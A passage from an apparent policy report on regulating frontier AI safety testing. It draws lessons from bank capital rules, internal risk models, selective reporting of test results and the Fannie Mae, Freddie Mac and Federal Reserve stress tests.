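An audit of whether a developer's tests were rigorous is like the tax, since somebody has to search the company's records to find a fault. A pass mark on a prescribed test, such as AISI's Last Ones range, is more like the ban. However, outsiders cannot see an unreleased model fail, so a breach is easy to detect only if the authority runs the test itself. After release, a competitor or academic could repeat a public test. China's approach loses part of this advantage because it lets providers write their own questions, and showing that those questions were too easy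 takes an investigation.

### Regulating how a developer manages risk

A third option is to regulate how the firm plans. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this with limiting outcomes and with requiring a particular technology. The government can limit outcomes if it can measure them, or something that tracks them closely, at low cost. It can require a technology that works if firms are alike and their technology is stable. The case for regulating management is strongest when neither condition holds.

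Frontier AI appears to be such a case. Regulators want to prevent catastrophes, so they cannot wait to count them. Developers build fairly similar models, but their methods change quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer treat such change as a form of variety among firms. A limit on test scores becomes attractive again if the scores closely track real danger.

Firms that are required to plan also need a reason to plan honestly and to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer give an example of how a regulator can weaken that reason. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a planning exercise will uncover something that saves it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of finding a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value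 of planning falls to −$100,000, so the firm has a reason not to look, or to hide what it found if it has already looked.

The American state laws carry a similar risk. They fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little in it.

Coglianese and Lazer think that firms in most industries have too little incentive to plan properly or to carry out their plans, so the government has to check both. It needs access to a firm's data, enough expertise to tell whether the plan fits the data, and a way to see what the firm then does.

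American meat plants have to write plans that identify their own contamination hazards and set limits for controlling them. The Department of Agriculture has inspectors in every plant it oversees, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that the inspectors typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate these plans.

Massachusetts is a more encouraging example. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had planned. This makes sense if using fewer chemicals saves money. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, but holding back a profitable model usually does not.

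Coglianese and Nash find in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies can produce good results, but the results are probably not large or reliable enough to make these strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Reporting every test or only the best one

Under any of these arrangements, a developer may be able to choose which results the authority sees. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.3 chance of passing any one test and a safe model has a 0.9 chance, where "passing" means that the result suggests the model is safe. These numbers are also illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the tests are independent.

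A developer runs five independent tests, each of which an unsafe model has a 0.3 chance of passing. If the developer reports only the best result, an unsafe model gets through unless it fails all five, so the probability that it gets through is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83. If the authority requires a pass on all five, the probability is 0.3^5 = 0.002.

| What the authority requires | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass |
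|---|---|---|
| A pass on one test, fixed in advance | 30% | 90% |
| A pass on the best of five | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three passes out of five | 16% | 99% |
| At least four passes out of five | 3% | 92% |
| Five passes out of five | 0.2% | 59% |

The developer may have chosen all five tests in each of the last four rows. The large differences between these rows come from what the developer has to report and how many passes the authority requires, so full reporting can matter as much as who chooses the tests. Requiring five passes is very safe but blocks 41% of safe models. Requiring four out of five looks like a better compromise here, but the authority can apply that rule only if it sees every result.

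Selection also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that one model in five is unsafe. If a model passes a single test fixed in advance, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 20% to about 8%. If the developer picked the pass from five results, the chance falls only to about 17%, so a reader who knows about the selection learns very little from the pass.

Prescribing one public test does not remove the problem. An unsafe model starts with a 0.3 chance of passing, but this rises as the developer learns to optimise against the test. Once it exceeds 0.83, more unsafe models pass than under the best-of-five rule. If the developer can take the official test five times and submit only the best result, and the results vary independently, an unsafe model's chance of passing is 0.83 even before the developer learns to optimise.

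The figures for passing several tests are too optimistic if the tests share a weakness, such as too small a token budget. Suppose all five tests give the same result half the time and are independent the other half. An unsafe model then passes all five about 15% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the tests were always independent. An auditor should therefore ask how different the tests are as well as how many the developer ran.

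### What monitoring can discourage

An authority's demand for every result the developer has can backfire, as Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) show in *Regulating a Model*. They study a regulator that relies on a bank's own risk models, and there is evidence that banks have understated their risks under this arrangement. In their theory, a bank can build two models, show the regulator the less informative one and use the other for its own decisions. The regulator chooses how closely to monitor the bank, and is more likely to find the hidden model if it monitors more closely.

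In the worked example, a bank with $1 in cash and $1 of debt can invest in a project that costs $1 and pays either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely states of the world.

| State | Chance of success | Society's expected gain | Shareholders' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.60 | +0.60 |

In state 2, the project loses money on average, but if it fails, the bank has only 0.30 left to repay its debt of 1, so creditors bear much of the loss. Shareholders therefore want the bank to invest in state 2 as well as state 4, while the regulator wants it to invest only in state 4.

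The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a coarse one that shows only whether the state is 1. When the coarse model rules out state 1, the project has a small positive value on average, so the regulator allows it.

In the first case, the regulator sees everything. If the bank builds the detailed model, it is allowed to invest only in state 4, which is worth 0.15 to shareholders on average. If it builds only the coarse model, it is allowed to invest in states 2, 3 and 4, which is worth 0.185. The bank therefore builds the coarse model, and society gains 0.05.

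If the regulator does not monitor, the bank builds both models and shows only the coarse one. It uses the detailed one privately to avoid state 3, where shareholders would lose. Society's gain rises to 0.10, so the regulator does better by not monitoring.

This depends on how much the bank values the information. If its debt is only 0.80, shareholders gain less from gambling in state 2. The detailed model is then worth 0.15 to them even under full monitoring, compared with 0.125 for the coarse one. So the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator sees it, and society gains 0.15, the best possible result.

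Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when a bank gains either a great deal or very little from better information. A bank that gains a great deal will produce the information even if it is fully monitored. If the bank gains very little, the regulator could encourage it to produce the information only by almost never monitoring it, and so would learn little. Partial monitoring can be best between these extremes. Leitner and Yilmaz see their findings as support for simple policy rules over complicated attempts to extract everything a bank knows.

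A company that sells an AI tool for finding software flaws wants to know how well its model hacks, so giving regulators full access to its cyber results may not discourage much testing. It has less commercial reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and may prefer not to test this thoroughly if a bad result would block release.

The bank in the theory can choose to stay ignorant because the regulator cannot or does not make it build a particular model. An AI authority could remove that choice for known risks by prescribing a minimum set of tests and requiring the developer to report every result. The developer would still decide how thoroughly to investigate risks those tests don't cover.

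## What happened when banks used their own risk models?

Banks reported less risk when their own estimates determined how much capital they needed, and the effect was generally largest at banks with the least capital to spare. Three studies support this, using data on German loans, large American loans and the trading losses of big international banks. European supervisors later corrected some of the error in a review of banks' models that took about five years.

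### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders. It absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive bigger losses. Regulators set a minimum because banks tend to hold too little capital when deposit insurance and government rescues shift part of the cost of a failure onto other people.

The first international minimum for bank capital, the Basel I agreement of 1988, was a crude fixed rule. It sorted a bank's assets into a few groups and gave each group a risk weight between 0 and 100%. Loans to companies had a weight of 100% and the capital requirement was 8%, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan, whether the company was thriving or struggling. Riskier companies pay more interest, so banks had a reason to lend to them.

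Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks choose between this standard approach and one that used their internal models. A bank with an approved model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. It relies mainly on the borrower's accounts, but may also consider factors such as the quality of its management. A formula in the regulation then converts the probability into a risk weight. In the simpler version, the regulation fixes the formula's other inputs, including the share of a loan that the bank would lose in a default. In the advanced version, the bank estimates those as well.

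Suppose a bank lends €100 million, unsecured, to a company with a 0.54% chance of default. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), the formula gives this loan a risk weight of 76%, so the bank needs about €6.1 million of capital. If the bank instead reports a 0.38% chance of default, the risk weight falls to 65% and the capital requirement to about €5.2 million. The loan is just as risky, but the bank has freed €0.9 million of capital to support other lending.

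Basel II prescribed the metric and the consequence, while the bank designed the test and a supervisor judged whether the test was good enough. To win approval, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. It then had to check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. This arrangement is much closer to an adequacy audit than anything in the American AI laws.

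### The same company under two systems

Behn and colleagues studied 1,603 German banks. Only 45 applied to use internal models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors had too many models to examine at once and held back the ones they did not trust, so each bank switched one portfolio at a time, over up to five years.

Behn and colleagues used this delay as a natural experiment. Banks had to report default probabilities even for portfolios still waiting for approval, where these estimates did not affect capital requirements. A company could therefore have loans from two banks, only one of which had its capital requirement determined by its estimate. Both banks were estimating the same probability, because German loan contracts usually put a company in default on all its loans if it defaults on one.

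The study covers loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012, from the central bank's credit register. In simplified form, the main comparison is:

log(reported probability) = company-year effect + bank-year effect + δ × M + loan characteristics

M is 1 if the estimate determines the capital requirement and 0 otherwise. The company-year effect removes differences in how risky companies really were in a given year, and the bank-year effect removes differences in how optimistic banks were in general. δ is the remaining difference associated with using the estimate to set capital. Reported probabilities were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital. For the median loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

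The simple averages for the 45 banks show the same pattern.

| Average | Portfolios awaiting approval | Portfolios under approved models |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight from the formula | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans with the lower reported risk defaulted more often. Regulators had intended to give banks a small discount to offset the expense of adopting models, but risk weights fell by much more than that. The recession explains part of the gap between estimated and actual defaults, since estimates from past data tend to be too low in a downturn. However, the German economy began to recover in 2009, and the approved models still underestimated defaults every year through 2012.

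To estimate the effect on capital, Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under approved models into four equal-sized groups by their reported probability of default. They then replaced the banks' estimates in the formula with actual default rates.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
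|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Required capital for the unsecured part of these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of the increase.

That total is rough, and the method probably exaggerates the error in the lowest group, because sorting loans by estimated risk concentrates honest underestimates there. But honest mistakes should also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and defaults exceeded the estimates there too. The same-company comparison doesn't have this sorting problem, so its figure of 22 to 29% is more reliable.

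### Signs that the banks knew

Banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even compared with other loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that they knew about the extra risk when they priced the loans, though they left it out of the estimates they gave supervisors. Similarly, the bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's theory shows the regulator one model and uses another for its own decisions.

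The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the rest. The credit register does not record rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment schedules and companies' total interest payments, which they could do for only 11,759 of almost 300,000 observations. Lenders also set rates for reasons besides the chance of default, and might charge more for loans that tend to default together, because those are more dangerous in a crisis. But the loans under approved models defaulted more than other loans in both good and bad years, whereas loans with that tendency should have defaulted less in good years and more in bad ones.

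The understatement was also greatest where banks gained the most from it. Under the formula, the same small cut to the estimated default probability saves more capital on a loan to a safe company than on a loan to a risky one, and estimates for safe companies were the furthest below actual defaults. Among loans to the same company in the same year, banks reported lower probabilities if they had less capital or depended more on lending for their income. In the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, the estimates were not too low. Bank size did not fit the pattern, because the larger of the 45 banks understated default probabilities less than the smaller ones.

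Banks' default estimates for existing loans did not fall noticeably when their portfolio moved to the new system, and a supervisor would easily have spotted such a fall. The underestimation was in new loans, which had no earlier estimate for comparison. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than on loans made in the year before it, and by about 1 point more in 2010. For loans outside the model-based system, the year of origin made no significant difference.

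Banks could not alter an approved model without permission, but they had some control over its inputs. For example, a loan officer who doubted a company's management might leave those doubts out. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud.

### Other explanations for the German results

There is evidence against the explanation that banks got their most optimistic models approved first. Supervisors held back weaker models, and the early ones were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. This explanation also would not account for why the error was concentrated in new loans. Banks could also have submitted models that were too optimistic about safe companies and too pessimistic about risky ones, so that the average looked right while the capital requirement fell. The pattern across companies partly fits this strategy, but the average was wrong too.

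The winner's curse could also explain the low estimates, even if every bank was honest. When several banks compete to lend to a company, the one that most underestimates the company's risk may offer the best terms and win. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, and their classification may add to the problem. If a loan's portfolio switched to the model-based approach during the study, they count the loan as model-based only after the bank has lent the company more money. They reply that banks charged more for model-based loans, which is odd if the banks thought those loans were safer.

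Approval might also have made the models too rigid by stopping banks from updating them as conditions changed. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But loans under the advanced version of the approach, which gave banks more freedom, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the simpler version. This is some evidence against the rigidity explanation, although the comparison uses averages, and the differences were often not statistically significant once Behn and colleagues controlled for the company and the bank.

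Finally, supervisors may have known about the understatement and tolerated it to encourage banks to adopt models and lend more, though central bankers' later speeches suggest otherwise. In 2014 Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, said the risk-based approach had flaws that needed fixing. Behn and colleagues can't tell whether supervisors were naive or captured by the banks.

Whatever the cause, a bank with too little capital is less able to absorb losses, so even an innocent error defeats the purpose of the rule. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Stiffer penalties might deter a bank from hiding bad news, but they would do little about the winner's curse.

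### Large banks gained

An internal model requires data, specialist staff and years of work with supervisors. The average bank that adopted one had €133 billion in assets, compared with €1.3 billion for the average bank that kept the standard approach. After the reform, the adopters increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. Among the adopters, loans in approved portfolios grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios still awaiting approval, which makes it more likely that the lower capital requirement caused the increase.

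The reform therefore helped the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Behn and colleagues do not conclude that it made society worse off, because the extra lending may have had benefits they did not measure. In AI, similarly, only the largest developers might be able to afford to design and defend their own tests.

### American loans and traders' losses

The German study compares estimates that affected capital with estimates that did not. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compare banks with each other. They use American regulators' records of syndicated loans, which several lenders share, so each lender reports its own estimate for the same borrower at the same time. The data cover 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

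For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate. On average, the most optimistic bank was 25% below the median, and the most pessimistic was 69% above it. Banks with less capital were more optimistic. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with an estimated default probability 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk weight of a typical loan by a third.

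Because the median estimate may itself be wrong, this design shows that banks disagreed systematically but not which of them were right. Weakly capitalised banks might simply have been more relaxed about risk. To test this, Plosser and Santos followed individual banks over time and found that a bank's estimates fell relative to other lenders' when its own capital ratio fell. The link was stronger for private companies, where less public information is available and banks have more discretion. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks used to set those rates.

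This evidence calls for some caution because some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements, and because the result was not statistically significant for the American banks alone on one of the two measures of capital. Plosser and Santos also found a stronger link for riskier loans, while Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safe ones, yet both teams explain their result by the shape of the same formula. The two findings are compatible, because a risky loan needs a larger cut in percentage points to save a given amount of capital, whereas Behn and colleagues compared proportional errors. But because the explanation can fit either pattern, it supports deliberate behaviour less strongly than it first appears to.

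Neither team could check an individual estimate quickly, because defaults are rare. Estimates of trading risk can be checked faster. Banks estimate their "value at risk", an amount that trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average about 0.63 such days per quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted the days when losses exceeded this amount at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

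The overall average was 0.54 per quarter, close to what accurate models would produce. But it was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and then fell to 0.15. A regulator who looked only at the overall average would have thought the models accurate, even slightly cautious, although they failed during the crisis.

Sudden market swings could account for the crisis figures without any misreporting. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more days of excess losses in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. Taking more risk should not by itself produce this result, because an honest bank that takes more risk also reports a higher value at risk.

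A bank might still have had a poor model that happened to fail as its equity fell. To test whether incentives played a part, Begley and colleagues used the way regulators penalize inaccurate models. A bank whose losses exceed its value at risk on five days in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so it has a strong reason to avoid the fifth such day and less reason to avoid later ones. Banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. Bad models that kept failing could explain some of that difference, but model quality is unlikely to change abruptly between the fourth day and the fifth. The link between low equity and excess losses was also stronger above the threshold.

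JPMorgan's "London Whale" affair shows how much a bank's reported risk can depend on its choice of model. Early in 2012 the bank adopted a new value-at-risk model for a large portfolio of credit trades, and the reported risk fell by about half, although the new model had not made the trades any safer. The bank returned to the old model in May, after losses had begun to mount. Begley and colleagues put the eventual loss at about $6.2 billion. One case can't show how common such changes are, but it gives any authority that tracks a company's results over time a reason to check whether the test has changed.

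### Was weak review to blame?

A defender of audited models could blame the supervisors for approving bad ones. Europe later seriously tested this argument. In early 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began reviewing their internal models together with national supervisors. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, with more than 5,800 findings of deficiencies, about 30% of which the ECB rated as severe.

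For loans to households and small businesses, 67% of investigations found at least one severe problem with estimates of default probability, and 95% of those that examined estimates of how much the bank would lose in a default found one there. Models for large companies and other borrowers that seldom default did no better, largely because banks had few defaults to learn from. Some findings reflected unclear guidance or past differences between national authorities, so the total of 5,800 does not measure how often banks tried to cheat.

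The review led to 253 formal decisions, 74% of which restricted how a bank could use a model or required it to adjust the results. Together with the model changes the ECB approved, these restrictions raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by about €275 billion, or 12%. Banks must hold capital equal to a fraction of their risk-weighted assets, so at the basic 8% requirement, this increase meant about €22 billion in additional required capital.

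The report appeared in April 2021, more than five years after the review began and 14 years after Germany introduced the models. The ECB calls the review the largest project its banking supervisors had undertaken. Behn and colleagues say around 100 people worked on it. If all of them had worked full-time for five years, that would be about 500 years of skilled work. This is probably too high for that group, but it excludes the banks' own staff. Many banks then had another 12 to 18 months to correct their faults.

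So weak review was part of the problem, and better review produced real corrections, though it is less clear how much of the understatement it removed. The 12% is far below the 76% in the German study, but it covers different loans, other kinds of risk and a later period. More capital also does not in itself show that the estimates have become accurate. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, subject to its restrictions.

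The ECB also noticed that its decisions varied with how specific the regulations were. It often told banks to document, analyse and justify their choices better where the regulations left them free to design their approach. It was more likely to tell them to change a calculation where the regulations were more specific, as on how to calculate a default rate. Even with the ECB's power, it was easier to demand a different answer when it could cite a rule.

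Errors are even harder to detect when defaults are rare. Suppose a bank has 500 loans, each with a 0.54% chance of defaulting in a year, but reports 0.38%. It will average 2.7 defaults a year instead of the 1.9 its model predicts. If defaults are independent and the supervisor investigates whenever there are five or more in a year, it will catch the error in only about one year in seven. German supervisors examined models one at a time and did not see interest rates, whereas Behn and colleagues could pool 237,985 observations. An authority that can combine results across companies is much more likely to detect a bias that can't be seen in any single company's results.

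Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models built by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion and support later international reforms that limit how much a model can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Their data end in 2012, so they do not test whether a review as thorough as the ECB's would have prevented the understatement.

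### The American proposal to drop most models

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other main US bank regulators proposed to end the use of banks' internal models for two of the three main kinds of risk. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a summary of the official notice, these are credit risk, which includes loan defaults, and operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. For the third, market risk, the standard method would become the default. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a bank could still use its own model with supervisory approval, but only for trading desks where the model is robust enough, so it could keep a good model for one desk even if its model for another was rejected.

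This division fits the evidence. A trading desk's model can be checked against its results every day, whereas errors in a model of defaults may take years to show. But Begley and colleagues' results suggest that even with daily checks, banks are still tempted to understate risk when they are short of capital.

Regulators can drop banks' models without demanding more capital. According to the law firm Debevoise (2026), the agencies expect the March proposal, together with parallel changes to stress tests, to reduce requirements modestly. The March proposal replaces one from 2023 that met strong opposition. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that recent final and proposed rules would together lower the main capital requirement by 5.6 to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. An authority that takes measurement away from companies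 still has to decide how strict to be, and it can choose to be lenient.

The proposal is not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

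## What happened when supervisors fixed the test?

When supervisors wrote the test, banks could no longer supply a flattering estimate. But some of the tests went out of date, and firms found ways to pass others without becoming safer. In the worst failure, the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported passing their official test every quarter until the government had to rescue them. Fixed tests worked better when supervisors kept them up to date. They also made it easier to compare firms and punish a clear breach.

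### Six years of passes

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and told it to base their capital requirement on a stress test, which estimates how much a firm would lose in an imagined crisis.

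*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes how the test used a statistical model to estimate how likely each kind of mortgage was to default or be repaid early, based on features such as the loan's age and its size relative to the home's value. OFHEO applied the model to each company's current loans, assuming ten years of unfavorable house prices and interest rates. It then subtracted the expected losses from the expected income. Each company needed enough capital to survive the ten years, plus 30% for management and operational risks.

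OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in the third quarter of 2002. In a series called *Fannie Mae Papers*, prominent economists concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters the test was in force, although corrected accounts later showed that Fannie Mae had only just met the requirement in 2003. The test was also less demanding than the simple minimum ratio that applied alongside it. From 2003 to 2007, the test required Freddie Mac to hold capital of less than 2% of its assets, while the simple ratio required between 3% and 4.5%. On 6 September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

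### A stale model and a mild scenario

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They first gave OFHEO's model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so any remaining error had to come from the model, not the scenario. In 2007 and 2008 the model predicted that about 0.5% of these mortgages would default over two years, but 2 to 2.5% did.

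OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the model every quarter, using the latest seven years of data, would have roughly halved its errors after 2006. Adding local unemployment and county house prices improved the forecasts further, but credit scores made little difference.

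OFHEO's crisis scenario was also too mild. It was based on an earlier regional slump in which house prices fell 11% from peak to trough, whereas the national fall after 2006 was almost 18%. In the scenario, prices rose by 2% over the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are at increasing risk of default.

To separate the two faults, Frame and colleagues calculated when each version of the test would have required more capital than the legal minimum for mortgage guarantees, which was 0.45% of the amount guaranteed.

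| Version of the model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 |

The published version showed a shortfall only in the quarter when the companies failed. Frame and colleagues say that an updated model with added variables would have revealed it a year earlier, although their detailed dates suggest about nine months. By the time of the rescue, the updated model would also have required much more capital, about 3.7% of the loans compared with 0.51% under the published one.

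Correcting either fault alone would have produced the warning about nine months earlier, and correcting both would have produced it almost two years earlier. However, the harsher scenario relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. OFHEO is easier to blame for the stale model, because it could have re-estimated the model with data that existed at the time. Frame and colleagues also point out that a scenario severe enough to prevent every failure might cost more than it saved.

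The test also assumed that the companies would take on no new loans, but more than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved versions of the test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. A safety test run on an AI model's release date has a similar limit if the developer keeps changing the model afterwards.

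### The duty to publish

The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test and to make it specific enough that anyone with the right data could apply it. OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements and investors needed to evaluate the test.

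Any important change then required another round of public rulemaking. Frame and colleagues believe this helps explain why OFHEO never updated the model. They also argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management.

The evidence that publishing the test did harm is weaker than the evidence that leaving the model out of date did. OFHEO issued technical amendments in December 2006, so the law allowed at least some changes. The companies also had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget, and this gave the agency another reason to leave the test alone. Frame and colleagues do not show that the companies chose loans to exploit the model's errors, and observable lending standards slipped only modestly. Even without gaming, a fixed test can fail when conditions change.

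Publication also had a benefit, because it let Frame and colleagues rerun the model with commercially available data and find out what was wrong with it. In principle, an outsider could have noticed the growing error before the rescue.

### Should the Federal Reserve publish its models?

The Federal Reserve faces the same question about its stress tests. The first one, in 2009, was a success. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury during the crisis, recalls that regulators tested 19 large financial institutions against a recession deeper than forecasters expected. They told ten to raise $75 billion in total, and nine of those ten found private investors within six months. Publishing bad results was easier because the government stood ready to supply capital if private investors would not.

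The Fed now tests large banks every year. It writes the scenario and applies its own models to data from the banks, so it makes all five of the decisions described earlier. Since 2020, each bank's result has directly affected its capital requirement through a "stress capital buffer". The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If the test projects that the ratio will fall from 12% to 9%, and planned dividends are worth 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%.

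The Fed's scenarios are much harsher than OFHEO's. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Reg Report, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026).

For years the Fed published the scenarios, the results and a description of its methods, but not the full models. Barr defends this and compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. His best example of gaming is the "macro hedge". In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually stopped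 the practice.

This example only partly supports Barr. The banks did this without seeing the full models, because they only needed to know that the Fed would assume a deep recession. But the full models would give them many more opportunities. For example, a bank could look for assets whose risk the Fed underestimates and buy more of them.

In a statement on the disclosure proposals in October 2025, Barr added that banks would object to assumptions that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that were too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test. He also feared that banks would all rely on the Fed's models and crowd into the same assets, and that the Fed could not make the models secret again if disclosure proved a mistake.

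The banks argue that because the test sets a binding requirement, they should be able to see how it works and challenge it. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed to make it publish the models and scenarios for comment. Bowman, the Fed's vice chair, also favours disclosure. Reg Report quotes her as saying that feedback should make the models more effective and fairer, and the Fed more accountable. The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gives some support to both sides, since OFHEO's public process discouraged changes but its published equations let outsiders find the errors.

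In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish nearly everything about the test. A Federal Reserve (2025) memo lists each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations. Under the proposed timetable, described by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, final ones by 15 February and the model documents by 15 May. It would also respond to comments on important model changes before making them.

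The proposals changed the models as well as disclosing them. Barr said the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected a new model of bank revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model relied partly on the industry's own estimates, and this gave banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

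In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing buffers in place until 2027 while it waited for public feedback, as Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported. Barr dissented, and in a statement that month he called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The 2026 test then projected that the 32 banks' combined capital ratio would fall by at most 1.6 percentage points, down from 1.8 the year before. According to Terris and Shahbaz (2026), projected losses were the lowest in at least seven years. The headline result doesn't show whether the banks became safer or the test became easier.

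The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important model changes, and will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (Bao, 2026, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed expects averaging to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the larger loss will count.

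Bank trade groups welcomed the rules, saying they would make the tests more accurate and help banks plan their capital prudently. Barr cast the only vote against them. It is too early to measure whether disclosure has increased gaming.

Barr would prefer to set the capital buffers by ordinary regulation rather than the stress test. The Fed could then keep its models confidential and vary the scenarios to look for hidden weaknesses. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that this would be poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive.

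The case for secrecy is stronger for AI in one respect, because a developer can train a model directly on published test questions. An authority could publish its scoring method and keep the questions secret, but developers would then find it harder to challenge a bad question.

### Credit lines that lasted 364 days

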